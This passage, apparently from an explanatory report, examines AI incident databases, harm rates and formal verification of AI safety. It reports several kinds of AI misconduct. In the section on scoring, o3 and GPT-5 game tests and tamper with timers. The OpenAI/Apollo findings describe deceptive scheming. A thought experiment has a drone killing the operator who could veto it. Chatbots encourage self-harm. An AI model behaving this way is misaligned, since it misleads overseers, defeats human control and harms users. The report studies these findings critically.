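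Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three databases as they stood in September 2026. Before counting, they removed duplicates, dropped hazards and treated later lawsuits as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. The merged data is cleaner than any of the three databases, but all three depend on the news, so it still leaves out harms that were never reported. The researchers acknowledge this and add that the databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies.

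Many entries also have nothing to do with unintended consequences. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI. In 198 of them (40%), someone used the system to do harm on purpose, for example by faking a company director's voice to steal money. These harms are serious, but they do not show that systems steered toward a target tend to cause damage their designers did not foresee. Anyone who cites the size of a database as evidence for that claim should first remove the cases of deliberate misuse.

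The proportions depend on which systems a researcher includes. An earlier study of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI found that most were not malicious and that most victims were using the system. Li and colleagues found that most victims of generative AI had not used it. They attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative AI and older systems, which seems plausible because faked images usually show someone other than the user. But the studies also chose and classified their cases differently.

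News interest also changes over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained a larger share of coverage while others have lost share. A theme can become rarer in the database because the harm became rarer or because editors lost interest in it.

### Incidents compared with usage

Incidents may be rising simply because AI is used more. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, and say the AIID is not such a measure. Two groups have tried to find one.

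In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured AI incidents relative to usage, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. Their incident index combined four indicators for advanced AI: AIID incidents, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic on matters such as reported content and banned accounts. Their usage index combined the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models processed, and business spending on access to models. They set each indicator to 1 in 2023 where they had the data and averaged the results. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to 19.6% of the 2023 level.

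The direction of the result does not depend on any one indicator. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two indicators each time, and it fell in 44 of them. But leaving indicators out does not correct a bias that most of them share, and the researchers list several:

- News media may report more AI incidents when AI is fashionable, and fewer once such incidents become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is by far the larger effect.
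- Companies that invest more in detecting abuse will find more of it. Their figures also include harms they prevented.
- The number of lawsuits depends on the law and on lawyers as well as on how much harm occurs.
- Newer models work through problems at length before answering, so they process more text without necessarily being used more.

Underreporting could account for the whole decline. The true rate would be unchanged if the share of incidents that these indicators pick up had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. A fall that large in two years would be surprising, but a database that depends on a few volunteers could hardly have grown nineteenfold to keep up with usage.

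The one comparison within a single company suggests a smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only 12.5%, while the combined index fell by an average of more than half per year. Better detection at OpenAI may have hidden some of the real improvement, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two.

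The index doesn't show an absolute rate, so it would look the same whether one conversation in a hundred or one in a million went wrong in 2023. It also counts all incidents equally, although Trout and colleagues believe the worst ones are becoming more severe. They contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death cases of 2025. Their lead author works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, which may give him an interest in showing that AI risks are serious but insurable. In the appendix, he and his colleagues are nevertheless frank about the calculation's weaknesses.

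Mengesha and colleagues did estimate an absolute rate for one harm, bad chatbot responses to Americans who raised suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of those in 2025. The rate of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, although their number rose by two-thirds.

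This result depends mostly on OpenAI's own tests, which scored several models on deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm. From those scores, the researchers assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% after that. They applied these percentages to ordinary conversations and to other companies' chatbots. The true rates are probably lower if ordinary conversations are easier to handle, and may be higher on services that act as a friend or partner. The researchers give only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

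Even so, the estimate gives some idea of what the databases miss. The OECD monitor held three individual cases for 2025, against an estimated 4 million bad responses. The figures measure different things, since most of those conversations presumably did not end in physical injury. But the three cases show almost nothing about how often chatbots respond badly to suicidal users.

### How often models exploit their scoring

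Unlike catalogues, tests can show how often a model fails, because testers decide how many attempts it makes. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted how often OpenAI's model o3 cheated on two sets of tasks. Cheating meant getting a high score without doing the work, for example by tampering with the program that timed a solution. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts, including every attempt at one of the tasks. On HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks, the rate was about 0.7%.

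The same model was therefore more than forty times as likely to cheat on one set as on the other. METR thought this was probably because the model could usually see exactly how its work would be scored in RE-Bench, but usually couldn't in HCAST. Either figure, quoted as o3's overall cheating rate, would badly mislead people who used o3 for other tasks.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the automated tests for programming problems so that they contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so any model that passes has exploited the tests. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The rate is high partly because exploiting the tests was the only way to pass, which is seldom true of ordinary programming work.

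*ImpossibleBench* also solves the detection problem, because it counts every pass as an exploit and nobody has to judge whether a solution is dishonest. METR could count only the cheating that its staff and software recognized, so its rates are minimums.

These figures all describe 2025 models, and later models may cheat more often or less often. Like the Chicago classroom figures, they measure faked results, not the harm a system causes when it actually meets an objective that omits an important variable.

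### The tank detector and the simulated drone

Lists of AI failures also contain legends. In a story that teachers of machine learning have told for decades, the US Army trains a neural network to recognize tanks hidden among trees. It works perfectly on the researchers' photographs but fails in the field. Someone then notices that all the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

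The essayist Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the tank story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They differ on the weather, the army and how people discovered the mistake, and none identifies a published experiment in which it happened. The earliest full version Branwen found in print dates from 1992. Researchers did train early pattern-recognition systems on photographs of tanks in the 1960s. Branwen thinks the story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk about this work and asked whether differences in brightness might explain the results. Later storytellers would then have turned his question into a finding. This account of the origin is a reconstruction, but the tank story is still apocryphal.

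The mistake it describes is real, and Zech and colleagues documented an example in 2018. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the others. The network could identify almost perfectly which system an image came from, and could use this to predict the diagnosis. It often performed worse on X-rays from hospitals it had not been trained on.

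The drone story was reported as fact for only a few days. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, a human operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalized it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give orders.

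The society published a summary, and news organizations around the world reported the simulation as a real event. The Air Force denied running one. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Nobody had run the simulation, but he still considered the outcome plausible.

The drone story was corrected quickly because reporters could ask the man who had told it. By the time the full version of the cobra story circulated, everyone who might have known whether it was true was long dead. The drone story is still sound as a thought experiment, because a system rewarded only for hits gains by removing anyone who can forbid them.

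### Summerfield's warning about anecdotes

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a related criticism of safety research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers do not share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers at the time collected striking anecdotes about apes that seemed to invent phrases. Herbert Terrace, who had led one of the projects, then studied videotapes of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was largely imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts.

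Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in research on scheming. They argued that researchers relied too much on anecdotes, described models too readily in human terms, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. An alarming transcript may come from one run in a thousand, or from a scenario in which researchers all but told the model what to do. Readers can't rule out either possibility unless the researchers report how many runs they made and how the model behaved in a comparable scenario without the incentive to scheme.

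Defenders of this research can reply that a single transcript, like a single documented case of harm, shows what is possible, provided the scenario did not simply instruct the model to deceive. A single transcript does not show how often models behave this way.

Some researchers have since supplied the counts. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that o3 had secretly withheld or distorted information in 13% of runs in a large set of test scenarios. The rate fell to 0.4% after they trained the model against this behaviour. These percentages come from a known number of runs, but the testers wrote the scenarios to provoke deception, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different. They also found that the trained model more often recognized that it was being tested, which may account for part of the fall.

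## What the cases can show about verified AI

People who argue against verified AI by citing past interventions draw at least four conclusions from them, and evidence that supports one conclusion can be useless for another.

| Conclusion about a proved system | Evidence it needs | What past interventions offer |
|---|---|---|
| It can harm something its model omits | An account of what the proof covers, or one sound case | More than enough |
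| It probably will | A base rate from interventions that resemble it | Rates from 0.1% to over 30%, all for other things |
| It will harm one thing rather than another | Accurate, detailed cases | Some good cases mixed with legends |
| The worst harm could be enormous | Data on rare, extreme harms | Very little |

A proof covers only what its model includes, so harm outside the model is possible, as with the fish below the dam. This follows without historical evidence, so a real case can make the point easier to grasp, but more cases would not strengthen it. Engineers of verified AI accept that such harm is possible. They disagree with their critics about how likely serious omissions are, which depends on how much of the world a model can cover.

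### Uncertainty in the world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Its definition requires the model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of what could happen. The model can still omit effects that matter only to something the specification leaves out. For example, if nobody thought to mention fish in the specification, water temperature is not relevant to it, and a model without temperature meets the definition.

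The model must also represent two kinds of uncertainty. With Bayesian uncertainty, designers assign probabilities to the alternatives, for example a 10% chance that a storm doubles the flow into a reservoir. With Knightian uncertainty, they know the alternatives but not the probabilities, so the proof has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian. The model would contain a set of things each person might do, and the verifier would check the specification against every one. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers can write good enough models by hand for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and they expect that AI will have to produce those models.

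They have several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that designers can allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose this chance is at most *w* at each step. If the verifier proves a policy safe for *n* steps, the policy should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − *w*)^*n*. With *w* at 0.01% and 1,000 steps, that is about 90%. But the guarantee still depends on a base rate, because no proof can supply *w* and someone has to estimate it from experience with similar models.

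Another answer is that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument applies better to deliberate harm than to side effects, which can occur without any plan, as the damage from cane toads did. Even a system that does plan needs only one workable way to cause harm, while its designers need a model that covers all of them.

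Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, but it doesn't show how often written models leave out something important.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the spacecraft would land safely or that its computer would not short-circuit. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for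 roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

He also argued that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model and that nobody could measure the starting conditions. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, he wrote, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that biologists do not even know what much of the body's RNA does.

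Several people replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Martinez Suñe pointed out that a specification can allow some probability of harm, so the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. A commenter on Dickson's essay added that the proposal for DNA machines included a narrower guarantee, that a machine cannot make specified pathogens. Engineers can check that without simulating a person. Both corrections are fair, but the narrower guarantee does not protect against pathogens that nobody has thought to specify.

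Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gave a longer answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is right whether the temperature is 20 or 49, and nobody has to measure the starting conditions perfectly. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can really happen and some things that can't. Ammann adds that a rough model is often enough. When Google DeepMind built a table-tennis robot, the soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to simulate. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most people.

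Overapproximation works well when a variable is listed but its value is uncertain. It helps less when nobody has listed the variable or nobody can bound its possible values. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would overapproximate human psychology. If the set of behaviours included everything a skilled manipulator could talk people into, the verifier probably couldn't prove much. Seshia and colleagues described the same problem of false alarms in the easier setting of traffic.

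*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed verifier can certify every system that complies with a policy if the systems can be arbitrarily complex. Some safe systems will therefore never be certified, but this doesn't mean that certified systems are unsafe. Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, had answered a related objection in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, writing that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs because they can design programs to be verifiable. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models whose error people can measure, which could help engineers estimate *w* for the variables in the model.

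### The state of the work in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this kind of work since mid-2024 through a programme that Dalrymple led and Ammann now directs. ARIA originally planned to fund specialised AI systems that would write models and proofs. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped this plan because it expected rapidly improving general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

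Ammann reports in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the agency moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. The original programme also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, so the programme has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, also names microelectronics as a likely early application.

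Proofs are becoming less of an obstacle. In his 2024 comments, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. Making proofs easier to produce does not by itself reduce δ, the chance that the model leaves out something that matters.

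The shift to cybersecurity also moves verification away from the settings where the famous backfires happened. Engineers can describe a firewall's surroundings far more completely than a cane field's. Stories about cane toads are therefore less relevant to the systems ARIA is verifying first than to AI systems that would act freely among people and ecosystems, where verification is much harder.

### Faults in formally verified software

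The nearest direct evidence comes from programs that already have proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three of them, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers work together to provide one service, and they have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. Each of the three had a machine-checked proof that it did this correctly. The researchers read the code and tested it under difficult conditions, and found 16 bugs:

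- Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Chapar's developers, for example, had assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a method of communication that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could cause old data to overwrite new data.
- Two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but when the researchers disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they knew of the omission and did not regard it as a bug.
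- Three were in the tools around the verifier. If the program that searches for proofs crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report success, even for a program that contained a false assertion.

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. But Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of the 555 bugs in that sample were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were research prototypes with few features, while the others were large products with many users to report problems.

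Most of these faults resemble the mud in the reservoir, because the surroundings behaved in ways the developers' model excluded. IronFleet's missing requirement is more like the cold water, since the proof did not cover something users would expect.

Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of this kind, which covered compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Its testers reported in 2011 that they had run randomly generated C programs through 11 compilers and looked for disagreements. They found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. Six of the CompCert bugs made it produce wrong code without any warning, and all six were in a part that the proof did not cover. Another two arose because the developers' mathematical description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction.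 The developers had assumed that another program would catch oversized numbers, and it did.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the faulty part. The testers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and found no wrong-code bugs in its newest version, though they found some in every other compiler they tested.

More recent work on verified components is also encouraging. Ammann cites an American military programme in which components such as seL4, the verified core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But it still matters what a proof covers. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a way to prove that an AI agent's actions stay within set limits. The theorem applies only to actions that pass through a verified checkpoint. It doesn't cover hardware faults, flaws in the operating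 system's core, or whether the agent's words are truthful or manipulative.

The same paper describes a proof that passes every check while leaving the running system unmonitored. This can happen when a safety condition is true only because it applies to nothing, just as "every guest was searched" is true when there are no guests. Fonseca and colleagues found a similar specification bug in Chapar, where a test meant to detect inconsistent data checked a condition that was always true at that point in the program.

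In each of these examples, the proved part did better than the assumptions around it. But the testers looked for programs that failed at their intended tasks or let attackers in. They did not measure damage to anything else, so we cannot use their results to estimate the base rate of harm to omitted variables.

### Whether past interventions resemble verified AI

Anyone who concludes that a verified system will probably do serious harm has to choose a reference class, and none fits well. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests medicines, arguing that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling medicines without them is. New American medicines have a mixed safety record, since 32% had a safety event after approval but only 1.4% left the market for safety reasons. The comparison also suggests that a verified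 system would need monitoring after its release, as medicines do.

Past rates of harm may overestimate the harm from verified AI, partly because its designers must write down their world model, which lets outsiders object to omissions. Such objections seem likely to prevent some harm, but this is conjecture, because nobody has compared similar interventions with and without a written model. Foreseeing a harm also does not always prevent it, as happened with the thistle weevil.

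Dalrymple and colleagues offer some evidence from engineering. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, though better materials and inspections presumably contributed too. These figures cover only collapse, which bridge designers include in their models, and not harm to the river or to the towns on either side.

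Operators can also withdraw an AI system more easily than they can remove a released beetle. They could deploy it for a limited period and shut it down unless the verifier approves it again. Ammann describes a design with two controllers, in which the advanced one may take the system only into states from which a simpler, more cautious one can recover. This protection covers variables in the model, but if the harm involves an omitted variable, someone must notice it while it can still be reversed.

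Other differences suggest that past rates are too low. A strong optimizer may reach states that earlier interventions never did. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal conditions can fail once a system optimizes against it. The board game with the hidden tiebreak is a small experimental example, but it is conjecture that verified AI would have this problem often enough to matter in the real world. They also propose specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which might reduce this problem because the system would gain nothing by pushing further, but it would still have its main task to optimize.

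Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create situations without precedent. As a modest example of how a safety record can go out of date, they suggest that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars after getting used to them. The idea that more capable systems could have a larger effect is again conjecture, though a reasonable one.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses one way an AI agent can keep a mistaken model despite its experience. The agent learns the model that best fits its data, but its own actions determine which data it gets. If it wrongly believes that an action is bad, it may never try that action and so never collect the evidence that would correct the belief. In the paper's mathematical framework, an action is in equilibrium if it produces data that support a belief that makes the action look best.

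Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on language models, not on verified systems, so it is only conjecture that the problem carries over. If it does, operators could compare a system's predictions with its observations for years and find no discrepancy, because the system never visits the states where the model is wrong.

A proof may also make people less vigilant. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold while the system is running. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* liked the idea but called monitoring "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a mistake, because the guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions do, and monitoring is how operators check them. A busy operator could make the same mistake and switch the monitor off to save money, though it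 is conjecture that many would.

Some of these differences are reasons to expect a higher rate for verified AI than the 0.8% for weed-control agents, and others are reasons to expect a lower one, but nobody has measured most of them. Applying the 0.8% rate to verified AI is therefore a guess, and so is assuming that a proof makes the rate negligible.

### A hundred deployments

Even a low rate of harm can matter if people deploy many systems. Suppose each deployment has a chance *p* of causing serious harm, and the deployments are independent, meaning that harm in one does not make harm in another more or less likely. The chance of at least one serious harm in 100 deployments is

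1 − (1 − *p*)^100

The table uses three of the rates measured elsewhere, none of which is an estimate for AI: 0.1% for conservation translocations, 0.8% for weed-control agents and 3.4% for results from crime programmes.

| Chance of harm per deployment | At least one harm: independent | At least one harm: half the risk shared | At least one harm: all the risk shared | Average number of harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
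| 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.8% | 55% | 33% | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| 3.4% | 97% | 83% | 3.4% | 3.4 |

If deployments are independent, the choice of reference class determines whether a serious harm is unlikely or almost certain. But AI deployments would often not be independent, because copies of the same system with the same world model would have the same omissions. In the column where all the risk is shared, either every deployment does harm or none does. At 0.8%, that means a 99.2% chance of no harm and a 0.8% chance of 100 harms at once.

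Dependence of this kind makes harm less likely to happen at all but much worse when it does, while the average number of harms stays the same. Deploying one copy first is therefore valuable. If the flaw shows up quickly, engineers can correct it before releasing the other 99. But the first copy gives no useful warning if the flaw takes thirty years to show up, as the thistle weevil's effect on native thistles did.

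Dependence also affects safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at a rate of one in *n* and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of one in *n*². Two independent safeguards that each miss 1% of dangers would then both miss only 0.01%. But suppose the dam's operators add a monitor that compares the real reservoir with the world model. It will detect the mud, because the water level will differ from the prediction. It will miss the cold water, as the proof did, because temperature isn't in the model, so it adds no protection against dangers of that sort.

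The formula (1 − *w*)^*n* similarly assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most *w*, however the earlier steps went. Without this assumption, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 1 − *nw*. With *w* at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the formula gives 37%, but the weaker guarantee is zero.

Uncertainty about the rate has an effect much like dependence. Suppose someone thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.4%. The chance of at least one harm in 100 deployments is then the average of 10% and 97%, or about 53%. Averaging the two rates first would give 1.75% per deployment and overstate the chance of harm as 83%. A run of 100 deployments without serious harm would reduce the uncertainty, shifting the odds to about 29 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, provided that people would have noticed any harm.

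### Which variables designers leave out

Designers deciding what to put in a world model need accurate cases more than a rate of unintended consequences. In several of the best-documented cases, the omitted variable was familiar but was someone else's concern. The cactus moth threatened plants in another country, the tall American chimneys caused acid rain downwind, and an English hospital's waiting-time target did not cover follow-up eye appointments.

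These cases suggest asking who lives downstream, who depends on the resources the target will divert, and what the designers' institution is not responsible for. A legend can lead people to ask the wrong questions, as the long food chain in the Borneo story does.

No set of questions will make a list of possible harms complete. A commenter on Dickson's essay described a program that exchanges ordinary messages with a database elsewhere on the internet and accidentally triggers an unknown bug there. Programmers can prove that their own program behaves as they want, but to prove that it harms nothing else, they would first have to list every way the rest of the world could be harmed. The commenter thought this was infeasible even for software, and much more so for biology.

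Engineers can search for some omissions systematically. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification probably lacks a requirement. With guidance on where to look, the tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification after an average of 18 attempts in one function and about 8,000 in another. A similar test for a world model might add a harmful side effect to a simulation and check whether verification fails. It would find only the kinds of harm the testers thought to add, but the testers need not be the people who wrote the model.

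Errors can also arise outside the model's predictions. Yu traces errors through six stages: the data a system observes, its memory, predictions, planning and actions, and the feedback it learns from. A model can include the right variable and still fail because a sensor measures it wrongly.

### Rare and extreme harms

Past cases are least informative about how bad the worst harm could be. Only one of the 512 weed-control agents did damage that researchers graded as massive, and nobody can estimate from one example how often still larger harms occur. If a kind of disaster has not occurred in *N* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/*N*. A thousand cases without a disaster are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%. Researchers would need about three million such cases to support a limit of one in a million.

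Future harms could also exceed the worst one so far. If 1,000 past interventions and 100 future ones come from the same process, the chance that the worst of all 1,100 is among the future ones is 100/1,100, or about 9%. This calculation doesn't show how much worse the new record would be than the old one. If harms twice as large are half as common, a harm that breaks the record has an even chance of being more than twice as bad as the old record. If they are one-eighth as common, the chance is one in eight. A few dozen disasters are poor evidence for choosing between these patterns, especially if writers collected them because they were spectacular.

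The assumption of a single process is also doubtful for AI. A general-purpose system might control many things at once, so it could do far more damage than a beetle that eats thistles. The researchers whom Dalrymple and colleagues cite on threats to human survival mostly argue from what a highly capable system with the wrong goals could do. Cases of failed bounties and pest-control programmes neither support nor refute that argument, because none of them involved an agent that could plan better than the people in charge.

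Dalrymple and colleagues propose that society set a limit on how often harms of each size may occur. Engineers call this limit a societal risk curve. Records of past interventions can help people judge whether a system meets the limit for small, frequent harms. For the largest harms, people would have to rely on theory and simulation, whose models may also have omissions.
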